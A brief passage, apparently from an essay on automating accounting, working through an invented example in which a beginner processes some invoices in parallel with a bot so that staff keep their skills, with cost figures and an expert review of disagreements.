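A company could keep some of the training at a modest cost. In the invented case, a beginner could do 200 of the 2,000 invoices by hand each month while the Bot did the same 200 separately. At six minutes each and the same $50 an hour, the beginner's 20 hours of work would cost $1,000, leaving $1,600 of the monthly saving. An experienced accountant could then review the invoices on which the two disagreed, and would find some of the Bot's mistakes as well as the beginner's.
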